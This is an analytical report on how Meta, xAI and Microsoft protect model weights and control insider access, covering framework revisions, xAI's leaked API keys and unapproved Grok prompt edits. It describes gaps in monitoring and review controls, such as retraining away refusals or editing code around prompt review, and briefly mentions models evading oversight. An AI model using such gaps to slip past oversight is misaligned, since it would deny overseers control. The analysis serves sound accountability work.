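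Meta unveiled Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Meta as positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers, which concerned developers who had built on Llama. Meta partly reversed course in August. It released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta trained Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, to imitate the larger Muse model, a method called distillation, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta did not publish the larger model's weights, so it still had those to protect.

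### Two versions of the framework

Meta set out its first rules on access in the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), published in February 2025. It replaced that framework with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026, one day before it unveiled Muse Spark. Both versions sort models into three risk levels and attach a security rule to each.

| Risk level | Security rule, February 2025 | Security rule, April 2026 |
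|---|---|---|
| Critical | Only "a small number of experts" have access; protections against hacking and exfiltration as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Heightened access controls for weights, overseen by the Chief AI Officer and/or the Director of Alignment and Risk, to prevent tampering and exfiltration, with the same qualifier |
| High | Only "a core research team" has access; protections against hacking and exfiltration | Heightened access controls for weights, and protections against tampering and exfiltration |
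| Moderate or lower | Depends on the release strategy | Depends on the deployment strategy |

In version 2, a model is at the high level if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a small group of unskilled people making a biological weapon. It is at the critical level if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if deploying it would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce that risk.

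Version 2 covers tampering better than the 2025 rules did. Those rules covered only hacking and exfiltration (copying data out of a company's systems), so they did not clearly apply to an employee who quietly altered a model.

But Meta also removed its only limits on who could have access. "A small number of experts" is vague, but a former employee could have contradicted it if 500 people had the weights of a critical model. Tom's Guide quoted the phrase at the time in *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. Nobody outside Meta can contradict a promise of "heightened" controls without knowing what the ordinary controls are.

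The new rule may also cover less. In 2025 Meta restricted "access", which most naturally includes using a model as well as reading its files, but in 2026 it restricted only access to the weights. An employee can send questions to a high-risk model through an internal tool without having access to the weights, so heightened controls on the weights might not affect that employee.

Meta promises to justify changes to the framework in a change log. There it records that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level and that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, but not that it removed the two access limits. Meta probably removed them because it now planned to deploy models it rated high, once it had added safeguards, and the engineers who operate a public service need some access as well as the core research team. Even so, Meta could have limited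 access to a larger group instead.

Meta applies the qualifier "technically feasible and commercially practicable" only to critical models, so its wording is firmer for less dangerous ones. The "technically feasible" condition is reasonable, because the most capable states might well target a critical model, and RAND's SL5 was not yet achievable in 2024. The "commercially practicable" condition is harder to defend, because a control that delayed a product by six months might count as impracticable.

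The named officers add some accountability, which the 2025 version lacked, but less independence. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and either of them can approve a model for deployment. The "and/or" wording also lets one of them oversee the controls alone. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, but every report will ultimately reach both officers, including any report that one of them has misused access. The procedure uses internal channels, without the outside contact that RAND recommends at SL4.

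At the moderate level, it makes sense for security to depend on deployment, because Meta may intend to publish the weights. For a closed model at that level, the rule sets no minimum for security. Meta partly fills this gap elsewhere in the framework by saying that models it releases meet "a baseline of controls" against theft or tampering by internal and external actors. This wording is close to SB 53's, but Meta names none of the controls. The statement refers only to models "we release under this Framework", so it isn't clear that the baseline applies to a model Meta uses only internally.

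### Whether strict limits would stop development

Meta argues, unusually, that strictly narrowing access to a critical model's weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a broader team needs to interact with the model. It will therefore continue development only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Suppose 400 engineers are training a model, and tests show that the half-finished version could already help a small group make a biological weapon. Under the 2025 rules for a critical model, Meta would have stopped development and limited access to a few experts. Under version 2, it must find safeguards that make the project acceptable. It is hard to see which safeguards would do that for misuse by the engineers themselves. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't restrain people who can retrain it. Monitoring would help, but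 the most direct safeguard is to let fewer people access the weights, which Meta says would be incompatible with the work.

Under a strict reading of the text, Meta would still have to stop, but the text also allows a looser reading, under which Meta could decide that monitoring was enough and keep all 400 people on the project. The same two officers would make that decision.

Meta also overstates the incompatibility, because it treats interacting with a model and being able to copy its weights as one permission. RAND's restricted interface lets people interact with a model without being able to copy its weights. Some research tools need full access, and RAND's caps may be too low for a team building a frontier model. These are reasons to raise the cap or improve the tools, but version 2 has no cap.

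### What Meta promised to publish

Meta makes two promises about disclosure in its framework. First, it will regularly assess whether its own use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe and, "as appropriate", give relevant authorities a summary in an internal-use risk report. The report will draw on monitoring and on tests designed around internal deployment. Second, Meta will provide faster updates if a model's dangerous capabilities increase with unprecedented speed.

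"As appropriate" lets Meta decide when a report is due, though SB 53 limits that discretion by requiring it to send California regular summaries. Those summaries are confidential, so readers can't tell how many Meta has sent or what they contained.

The other promise is firmer. Meta says its public preparedness reports "will include" an overview of how it secures model weights and guards against external or internal threats, along with evidence of risks seen during internal deployments. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published the day it unveiled Muse Spark, presents these reports as the way Meta will show that it is meeting its own standards. The first report is therefore a direct test of the promise.

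### Five bullets on weight security

Fortune (2026) covered the launch on 8 April 2026, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. It runs to about 156 pages, and section 1.4, on security practices, takes up less than one of them. The section has a short introduction and five bullets:

- Meta keeps a central inventory of model weights, tracks where they are throughout a model's life, and looks for copies that nobody has registered.
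- It gives each checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training, a sensitivity score, and applies stronger controls to those with higher scores.
- "Access to model weights is limited with read/write preventive controls and layered defenses."
- A central operation monitors continuously for unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and can investigate and contain incidents.
- Dedicated intelligence teams study potential attackers and use what they learn to improve security.

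Meta discusses access control there only in the third bullet. The table applies the eight questions to section 1.4, and to the framework where it adds something.

| Question | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Which assets? | Weights at every stage, including checkpoints; nothing on algorithmic insights |
| Which roles, or how many people? | No answer |
| Who approves access? | No answer for ordinary access; one or both named officers oversee the controls on critical models |
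| Does copying need a second person? | No answer |
| What is logged, and who reads it? | Continuous central monitoring; nothing on what Meta records or how much of it people review |
| Does it cover internal use? | Only through reports to authorities |
| Does the wording bind? | It describes current practice but sets no measurable limit |
| Has anyone outside checked? | No answer for weight security |

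Meta answers the first question best. Its inventory is valuable because it covers checkpoints as well as the finished model. The search for unregistered copies is even more valuable because it allows for errors in the inventory. The inventory resembles the register of copies in the European Code. Meta didn't sign the Code, but it uses the European terms "systemic risks" and "post-market monitoring" in this section, so it may have written the passage partly for European regulators.

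The sentence on access control is much weaker, because it would be true whether 20 people or 900 could read the weights. Its most useful words are "read/write", which suggest that Meta controls who can change the weights as well as who can copy them. The sensitivity scores could also matter a great deal, but Meta doesn't say which factors raise a score or which controls follow from it.

In Section 1.4, Meta only partly describes its practices against internal threats, as it promised to do. All the controls could work against a dishonest employee, but Meta never mentions employees or contractors there, or any measure specific to them, such as background checks or requiring a second person to approve copying. The section also has no notice that Meta removed details for security reasons, although the framework commits Meta to explaining redactions where it can. Meta hired outsiders, including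 the evaluation company Apollo Research, to test how Muse Spark behaves, but such tests don't show whether an employee could take the weights.

### A high-risk model and its unprotected version

Muse Spark should have triggered the framework's stronger security rule. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that deploying the model would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe, and it rated the model high risk in that area. Meta reported that the model scored substantially higher than human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. After adding safeguards, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

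Under the framework, the earlier rating, which Meta assigns before mitigations, determines the security measures it must implement before it can consider deployment. Meta should therefore have started its protocols for heightened access controls on Muse Spark's weights. It does not say that it did in either the governance section or the security section of the report. The governance section covers how the two officers reviewed the model and settled its risk level, and the security section covers a general strategy that could apply to any of Meta's models.

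Meta may have started the controls without mentioning them, perhaps because of a high sensitivity score. Or it may have treated the lower rating, after safeguards, as the relevant one. Meta could have settled the matter without helping an attacker by adding one sentence to confirm that the heightened controls were in place and give their start date.

The lower rating is of little use for judging the risk from insiders, because it depends on safeguards that apply to public users, including refusals of dangerous requests and monitoring for persistent misuse. Someone who copied the weights would escape the monitoring and could train away the refusals. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". The high rating is a better guide to the risk from someone who has that access.

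This also makes the line between high and critical hard to follow. Meta says in its framework that a critical chemical or biological risk can arise before full deployment, through stolen weights or internal use. But a model that would be dangerous if the public had it without safeguards would presumably be about as dangerous if a thief stole it and removed them. Meta may consider theft unlikely enough to justify the lower level, but then the level depends partly on access controls that Meta barely describes.

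A malicious employee also might not need to steal anything. For testing, Meta had a helpful-only version of Muse Spark that was not trained to refuse dangerous requests or answer them safely. The public system did so 98 percent of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes requests useful for making biological weapons.

Meta doesn't say in its sections on evaluation and security who could use this version, or whether anyone reviewed their questions. The group may have included people from outside the company. In its June report on a later Muse model, Meta names Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio among the consultants who supported its chemical and biological assessments. Their work included experimental design and testing. It is unconfirmed whether any of them could use a version without safeguards.

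### The later reports

The June report, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), covers a system in which several AI agents work on a problem together. Its security section has shrunk to two sentences, which refer readers to the April report and say that the same pillars still apply. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, has almost the same two sentences.

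The model changed more between versions than the security text did. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 percent of the hacking exercises in a test called Cybench on the first attempt, up from 65.4 percent for the original. Meta could no longer rule out a high risk in cybersecurity before mitigations, in addition to the high risk in chemistry and biology. It also opened the model to outside developers through an interface that lets them build their own agents, and it again made a helpful-only version for testing. The second area of possible high risk gave Meta a natural occasion to state whether it had tightened access to the weights, but it did not do so in the two sentences.

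Meta's disclosure on insider access did not grow between April and July. It is broader than in February 2025, because the five bullets include kinds of control that were missing from the first framework. However, Meta has dropped the two statements that a former employee could most easily have shown to be false.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August and 1.3 on 2 September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The framework requires a preparedness report for any new frontier model that Meta trains from scratch and releases, and for significant updates. It is unconfirmed whether Meta published reports for these two versions or for the closed Wonder models of October.

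Meta promises to update its report when a closed model becomes open, and to test the model against people who can retrain it, a case it left out in April. Both promises apply to October's Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* rates the much smaller Muse Glimmer moderate or lower for chemical and biological risk. It is also unconfirmed whether Meta published a comparable rating for Muse Spark Open based on tests that included retraining.

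## xAI's security paragraph and its leaked credentials

Outsiders have little evidence of how Meta's controls work in practice. xAI, which SpaceX now owns, has published even less than Meta about its controls, but several of its failures became public. In 2025 two people exposed credentials for its private models, and employees twice changed Grok's instructions without approval. Readers can compare xAI's security wording with these incidents, which happened while the company was writing it.

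### Five versions of the wording

xAI published the first draft of its safety framework on 10 February 2025. In the draft's only sentence on security, the company said it intended to adopt standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". xAI repeated the sentence unchanged in a second draft ten days later. Both drafts applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, so neither covered the weights it already had.

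xAI planned an update within three months and took six. xAI (2025) published the first finished version, the *Risk Management Framework*, on 20 August 2025. xAI (2025) renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* in a version dated 30 December, and xAI (2026) rewrote it with effect from 30 June 2026.

| Version | Attackers | Controls on access to weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
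| Drafts, February 2025 | A motivated non-state actor; xAI "intends" to stop one | None named | Adequate safeguards intended before "broad internal or external deployment" |
| August 2025 | The same; xAI claims its standards are already sufficient | None named | No safeguard named |
| December 2025 | The same claim | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | Review of catastrophic risks before "extensive rollout" |
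| June 2026 | Insiders and state-sponsored actors added; no claim that the standards are sufficient | The same three, with references to NIST 800-171 and SOC 2 | Not addressed by name |

The biggest change in August 2025 was that xAI replaced "intend to implement" with "has implemented", turning a plan into a claim about its present security. The claim is strong because it covers non-state actors, which include criminal gangs, rival companies and employees acting alone. Read literally, it implies that xAI could stop its own engineers, but xAI didn't name any access control that would do this.

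xAI did add a sentence in August about distillation. It said it had measures against large-scale extraction of "reasoning traces", the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. This is mainly a defence against customers and rivals who question the model from outside.

xAI first named specific controls in December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. In the introduction to that version, it said the framework complied with the law. But xAI wrote only of monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer" and did not mention modification or internal parties, which SB 53 also covers. xAI could reasonably reply that role-based access inherently applies to employees and limits who can change a file as well as who can copy it, but readers have to infer this.

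In June 2026 xAI widened the list of attackers and withdrew its claim to be able to stop them. In the December version, xAI claimed that a motivated non-state actor would fail to steal its critical model information, which an incident could disprove. In the June version, it says only that its defences are "designed to protect against" the listed attackers, which could remain true even if the defences failed. The new wording is probably more honest, since few security specialists would promise to stop every determined criminal, but it is also much harder to hold xAI to.

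Regulation seems to have changed the text more than xAI's own incidents did. All the leaks and prompt changes described below became public before 20 August 2025, but the version of that date adds no controls in response. xAI first named controls just before SB 53. It first mentioned insiders about a month before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on models like xAI's. It also borrowed the term "Security Goal" from the EU Code of Practice, whose security chapter it had signed.

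### What the June 2026 paragraph covers

xAI promises in the current version to "maintain a documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences should stop. The list includes sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats and state-sponsored actors, and xAI will review it at least once a year. xAI has published the goal's existence and its list of attackers, but not how capable an insider the defences should defeat. A goal that covers a careless intern and one that covers a senior engineer with administrator rights would both fit the description.

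xAI then says that it adopted its security standards "based on" NIST 800-171, a set of requirements for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. They include least privilege, the screening of staff and the separation of duties, so that no one person controls a whole sensitive process. xAI may have needed the standard for government work in any case. It announced in July 2025 that the Defense Department would use Grok under a contract worth up to $200 million, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported.

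NIST 800-171 would be a serious defence against insiders if xAI applied it in full to every system that holds weights. But xAI's wording, "based on", is a looser claim, and the company doesn't specify which requirements it meets or whether they apply to research systems. The standard also mainly protects confidentiality, and an engineer could secretly alter Grok's weights without leaking any information.

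xAI's paragraph also refers to SOC 2 Type II, an audit in which an independent accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. This is the closest the paragraph comes to outside verification. But the company chooses which of its systems the audit covers, and companies often commission these reports to reassure business customers about their data. xAI does not state that the audits covered the machines where it stores unreleased weights. A SOC 2 audit also does not normally include the simulated insider attack that RAND recommends at SL3.

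In the only clause about the weights themselves, xAI says it encrypts them, assigns access by role and monitors in real time for unauthorised transfers. Like the invented company's similar sentence, this would be true whether 20 or 900 people could read the weights. Encryption does little to show which is the case, because staff entitled to use the weights can normally have them decrypted. Monitoring is more useful, but xAI does not explain what triggers an alarm or whether the people who respond are independent of the people they watch.

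xAI says, "Access is tightly managed through least-privilege principles, role-based authorization, and regular reviews." This sentence ends a separate passage on how xAI secures its services and processing systems to protect "personal data and user content". In that context, it most naturally means that few employees can read customers' conversations. The same rules may apply to model weights, but xAI does not say that they do.

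The paragraph's scope has also narrowed in one respect. In August and December 2025, xAI claimed to protect "critical model information", a phrase broad enough to include training methods and unpublished designs. In June it named only weights and reasoning traces, though it may still protect the rest.

xAI doesn't answer the remaining questions in any of the five versions, including how many people have access, who approves it and whether copying needs a second person. It may have given much fuller answers privately in the report that the Code requires it to send to the EU's AI Office.

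### Internal use disappears from the text

xAI's treatment of internal use has been less steady than its treatment of weights. In the February drafts it intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before any broad deployment, "internal or external", and to check that its tests suited both. It removed these passages in August. What remained was a list of things xAI "may" publish, including the share of its code that its models write. That figure would be useful for judging how much the company relies on AI, but it says nothing about who can use an unreleased model.

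xAI returned to the subject in December with one sentence: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." "Oversight evasion" means a model escaping human supervision. The sentence committed xAI to a review at a definite point, which was more than it had offered before. But its only example was a danger from the model itself, and a review before rollout would not catch an employee who later used the model to plan a crime.

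The June 2026 text omits the December sentence. xAI now promises to proceed with a model's development, sale "and/or the use of the model" only if it judges the risks acceptable. xAI could argue that "use" includes use by its own staff, and may well intend this, since the phrase follows the European Code. But the December sentence was already a weak response to SB 53's requirements on internal use, and the June text has no obvious replacement for it.

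xAI has been more forthcoming about outsiders with special access. In December it wrote that it might let its models answer otherwise forbidden requests from "vetted, highly trusted users", such as safety auditors or large business customers. In June it described a possible tier in which only trusted parties, partners and government agencies get a model's full functionality. Neither version explains how xAI vets these people, or which of its own employees can use a model with fewer restrictions.

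### Two keys in public code

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove which account the request comes from. The company's server checks the key, runs the model and returns the answer. Anyone who has the key can therefore make requests as the account's owner.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the first case on 1 May 2025. A member of xAI's technical staff had left a key in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, found it on 2 March and automatically warned the employee, but the key still worked on 30 April. Almost two months after the warning, Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant at Seralys, came across the same key and wrote about it on LinkedIn.

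The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, by GitGuardian's count. GitGuardian described some as apparently unreleased or still in development. Others had names that linked them to particular work, such as "tweet-rejector" and one containing "spacex". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI seemed to have adapted some of the models with SpaceX data and others with Tesla data. But in its own account, GitGuardian called any view of the training data speculation. It had stopped investigating once it saw what the key could access, so the evidence that xAI used this data is suggestive at best.

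xAI was slow at first and then quick. GitGuardian needed several hours to find a suitable address for its report, because xAI's main website had no standard file with a security contact. Twelve hours after GitGuardian wrote, xAI asked it to submit the report again through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. A few hours later the repository disappeared and the key stopped working, but nobody told GitGuardian. xAI did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment.

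The second case came ten and a half weeks after xAI learned of the first. On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and had previously worked for several of Elon Musk's companies, published a script on GitHub that contained an xAI key. Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the key gave access to at least 52 models. The repository was removed soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report on 14 July. The date xAI revoked it is unconfirmed. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* pointed out that removing the repository was not enough, because others could already have copied the key.

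It is also unclear how many of the 52 models accessible with the key were private. The newest, whose name ended in 0709, dated from 9 July, the day xAI launched Grok 4, so it may have been the public version.

KrebsOnSecurity described the person who exposed the first key as an xAI technical staff member in its May report and as "another DOGE employee" in its July report. GitGuardian supports the May description, since the warning went to an address at xAI's domain. The person might have worked for both, but neither report establishes that.

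The more important gap is that neither KrebsOnSecurity nor Tom's Guide explains why a government employee had the second key, which opened dozens of xAI's models. The right remedy would depend on the reason. If the key dated from an earlier job, xAI had failed to withdraw his access when his role changed, and preventing that is one of the main purposes of role-based access control. If xAI or someone there gave it to him for government work, then xAI's insiders included someone at a federal agency.

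### What a leaked key gives away

Neither key gave anyone the model's weights, which stayed on xAI's servers, and xAI could end the access by cancelling the keys. The leaks therefore don't contradict xAI's August 2025 claim that a motivated non-state actor could not steal its critical model information. They also happened before xAI made that claim.

Outsiders can still gain from using a private model. A model adapted with a company's internal documents may repeat parts of them to anyone who asks the right questions, and GitGuardian worried mainly about the intellectual property of Musk's companies. An unreleased model may also have weaker safeguards than the public one, though nobody has shown that these did. With enough answers, a rival could also train its own model to imitate xAI's. In its security paragraph, xAI describes this technique, called distillation, as a quick and cheap way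 to reproduce advanced capabilities.

A stolen key also makes misuse harder to trace. GitGuardian told xAI that requests made with the first key would carry "the identity of the user", so a stranger's requests would appear under the employee's name in xAI's records. Investigators might tell the stranger's requests from the employee's by their location or timing, but only if xAI recorded those details.

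Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, went further and told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could use such access to "tweak" a model or plant malicious code. This is the weakest of the warnings because GitGuardian reported that the key could query models, but neither its account nor KrebsOnSecurity's contains evidence that the key could change them.

The first leak most clearly shows the value of least privilege. If the employee's project had needed three models, and xAI had issued a key that opened only those three and expired after 30 days, the same mistake would have exposed three models for at most 30 days, or 90 model-days. The real key exposed at least 60 models for 59 days, or at least 3,540 model-days, about 39 times as much. It seems unlikely that the employee needed all 60, because the models had such different purposes. Role-based access control would not have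 prevented this, because a role such as "researcher" can include every model the company has.

Caturegli thought the first leak pointed to "weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring". The public record supports him on key management, since a key with very wide access stayed valid for two months after a warning. The record is less conclusive on monitoring, because GitGuardian sent that warning to the employee and not to xAI's security team, and outsiders can't see whether xAI was watching how the key was used. After the second leak he spoke of "a broken security culture", but two mistakes by two people, one of whom may not have worked for xAI at the time, are weak evidence of that. GitGuardian criticises how xAI handled the report but doesn't blame it for the original error, because developers at companies of every size leak keys.

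No source reports that anyone misused either key, but this is weak reassurance because any evidence would be in xAI's logs, and xAI has not published any findings from them. California's SB 53 was not in force at the time, and it probably would not have required a report anyway, since nobody took any weights and nobody was hurt.

### Who can change Grok's instructions

The prompt changes are evidence about a different control, the review of an employee's edit before it goes live. In February 2025, users of X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

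Babuschkin blamed one person's attitude, but his explanation also showed that one employee could change a public chatbot's instructions without anyone else agreeing. Either xAI did not require a second person to approve such changes, or the requirement was easy to ignore.

By 14 May, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide", xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the employee who edited the prompt bypassed it. xAI then promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat reported that xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change.

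xAI promised a two-person rule for prompt edits, which is more specific than anything in its framework. The rule's strength depends on how xAI enforces it. If software blocks any edit that lacks a second approval, an employee has to defeat the software or persuade a colleague. If the rule exists only in a policy document, an employee can break it in the same way as in May. xAI has not said publicly how it enforces the rule, or whether the rule applies to executives and the administrators who could switch it off.

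Two months later, members of the US Senate asked xAI which checks and measures it had actually enacted after May (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). It is unconfirmed whether xAI replied. The three later versions of xAI's framework do not mention review of prompt changes, although they list system prompts among the safeguards that make its models refuse dangerous requests. An employee who can rewrite the prompt can therefore weaken one of xAI's safety measures without touching the weights.

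The letter followed a third episode, in which Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI traced the posts to a 7 July update to "an upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the model receives a user's message. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying the update had changed Grok's behaviour in an undesirable way. xAI removed the code and published a new prompt.

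The July episode is weaker evidence about insiders than the first two, because such an update can be an ordinary, approved change. If so, the May rule may have worked as intended and still let the update through, since reviewers stop only the changes they recognise as wrong. The rule may also have covered only the prompt file, in which case an employee could change what Grok reads by editing the surrounding code instead.

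The July incident also exposed a problem with relying on published prompts as a check. xAI blamed the incident partly on an instruction telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this instruction did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He noted that xAI was updating the public collection by hand, and suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Until it does, the collection shows only what xAI chose to upload, and an employee who adds an unapproved line is unlikely to upload it.

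All of these incidents became known because outsiders could see them on X or GitHub. An employee who misused an unreleased model inside the company would leave no public trace. The incidents are therefore good evidence that particular controls failed in 2025, but poor evidence of how often insiders misuse xAI's models. They also don't show that xAI is worse protected than a company whose products are less exposed. Whether xAI had comparable incidents in 2026 is unconfirmed.

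### The suit against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about Grok and planned to join OpenAI. The current status of the case is unconfirmed, including whether any court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit is also relevant to xAI's claims about its security. That same month, xAI published the framework which said its standards were sufficient to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. If Li did take valuable secrets, those standards didn't stop him, although xAI could answer that the material wasn't critical or that its monitoring helped it discover the copying. If the allegations are false, the case is not evidence about xAI's defences.

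xAI went to court over trade secrets, which can include methods and designs as well as model weights. A control designed to detect transfers of terabytes of weights would probably miss a few documents. xAI evidently considers such knowledge worth a lawsuit, but its security paragraph has not mentioned it since June 2026.

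## Microsoft's access rules and its record since the 2023 email breach

In February 2025, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* named insiders as a threat to the company's models, sixteen months before xAI did, and said which teams should have access to the weights. But the rule on insiders applies only once Microsoft rates a model high-risk or worse, and it is unconfirmed whether any model has ever received that rating. There is better evidence about how Microsoft guarded one of its most powerful cryptographic keys, because a US government board investigated how hackers linked to China came to use it in 2023.

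### Two versions of the framework

Microsoft (2025) published the first version nine months after signing the Seoul commitments. Microsoft (2026) revised it a year later to account for the EU Code and the new laws in California and New York.

The basic procedure is the same in both. Microsoft first tests a model's general skills, such as reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft examines it for specific dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and rates each danger low, medium, high or critical. The security measures depend on the rating before safeguards. As with Meta's models, this rating is a better guide to the risk from insiders than the rating after safeguards.

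| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trains with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that EU, California or New York law covers, and some heavily fine-tuned models |
| Dangers tracked | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds for either |
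| Repeat of the full assessment | At least every six months | When the model's risk profile changes materially |
| Publication of changes | "Where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material |
| Access to high-risk weights | Core research, safety and security teams | The same |
| Use of RAND's work | The 2024 study, as one source of good practice | Also the security levels, as a benchmark |

The last row shows the only real change to the security rules. Microsoft now refers to RAND's levels when it sets requirements for unreleased weights, but it does not say which level it aims for, so a company at SL2 could use the same wording as one at SL4.

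The new scope covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's presumption threshold and a tenth of Microsoft's earlier one. But Microsoft has dropped another trigger it used in 2025, which covered any model it was optimising for frontier capabilities, however little computing the training used.

### The rule for high-risk models

In both versions, Microsoft says a high-risk model will have security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It isn't clear whether "most" also applies to insider threats. Either way, the goal is close to RAND's SL3, but Microsoft doesn't mention SL3's caps on access or its requirement that several people approve each copy.

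It gives three examples of requirements instead. The first is restricted access, including "access control list hygiene". An access control list records which accounts may open a file or system, and hygiene presumably means removing accounts that no longer need access. Microsoft also limits access to the weights of its most capable models "other than for core research and for safety and security teams".

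This wording restricts access for people outside those teams but sets no limit within them. If Microsoft counted 600 people as core researchers, all 600 could have access without breaking the rule. Still, the wording is more informative than anything Meta or xAI now publishes about insider access, because a former employee could contradict it by showing that a product manager had a copy of a high-risk model. Meta had a similar limit in 2025 but removed it.

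The rule also leaves out server administrators. Microsoft trains and serves its models on its own infrastructure, so these administrators are its employees too, and most of them presumably don't work in research, safety or security. They may have no access to the weights, or Microsoft may not have thought of them as having access when it wrote the rule. The second example, layered defences that include encrypting the weights, could keep administrators out, but Microsoft doesn't say who holds the encryption keys.

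Microsoft's third example is security red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers who want to steal the weights. Microsoft will use outside testers "where appropriate". If the testers include someone with an employee's login, the exercise would resemble the simulated insider attack that RAND recommends. But Microsoft describes it only as a test against theft, so it may not cover an employee who alters a model without stealing the weights.

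### A looser promise for critical-risk models

A model is at the critical level if, for instance, it could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" for such a model but says the necessary practices need more work. Its requirements "will likely include" high-trust environments for developers, such as workstations that resist tampering and keep more detailed logs, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the devices or networks that hold the weights.

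These measures address insiders better than the examples for high-risk models do. A physical limit on bandwidth slows an authorised engineer as much as a hacker, and the engineer can't remove it by changing a setting. But the verb Microsoft uses doesn't commit it to either measure, so it could adopt neither and still keep its word. It used the same sentence in 2025 and 2026, so its public commitment was no firmer after another year of security work.

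Some tentativeness is reasonable, since RAND judged in 2024 that its highest security level was unachievable. Elsewhere in the framework, Microsoft makes a firmer promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Read strictly, this promise would stop work on a critical model that Microsoft could not protect from its own staff. But Microsoft decides whether it has reduced the risk enough, and its executives or their delegates make the final decision on deployment.

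### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|
| Which assets? | Model weights; nothing specific on research copies or training methods |
| Which roles, or how many people? | Core research, safety and security teams for the most capable high-risk models; no numbers |
| Who approves access? | No answer |
| Does copying need a second person? | No answer |
| What is logged, and who reads it? | More detailed logging on workstations, "likely", for critical models only |
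| Does it cover internal use? | Tests during and after training, but no rule on which staff may use an unreleased model |
| Does the wording bind? | "Will" for the goal at the high level, but only examples of how to reach it; "will likely" at the critical level |
| Has anyone outside checked? | Outside security testers "where appropriate"; no published results |

Microsoft discloses even less about how it protects models rated low or medium. It says only that every model in scope gets "robust baseline security protection," which it doesn't describe, and that it applies standards such as SOC 2 where relevant. SB 53's requirement to describe how unreleased weights are protected has no exception for models rated medium. California's Attorney General and the courts would decide whether Microsoft's wording is enough, and only for a model that meets the law's computing threshold.

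### Has Microsoft rated any model high?

Microsoft promises in the framework to publish each model's risk classification, but the documents that accompany two of its own recent models do not include one.

The first is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that the company says it built from scratch. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk rating and refers readers to a technical paper for the safety evaluations. It is unconfirmed whether that paper contains a risk rating. Microsoft, which is the model's provider, filled several other fields of the card, including training time and acceptable use, with a standard line saying that "the provider" has not supplied the information.

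The second is a more obvious candidate for a high rating in cybersecurity. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) describes a model released in July 2026 to find and repair security flaws in software. It works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models. When it replaced 80 percent of the models in MDASH, the system's score on CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws, rose from 88.4 to 95.95 percent.

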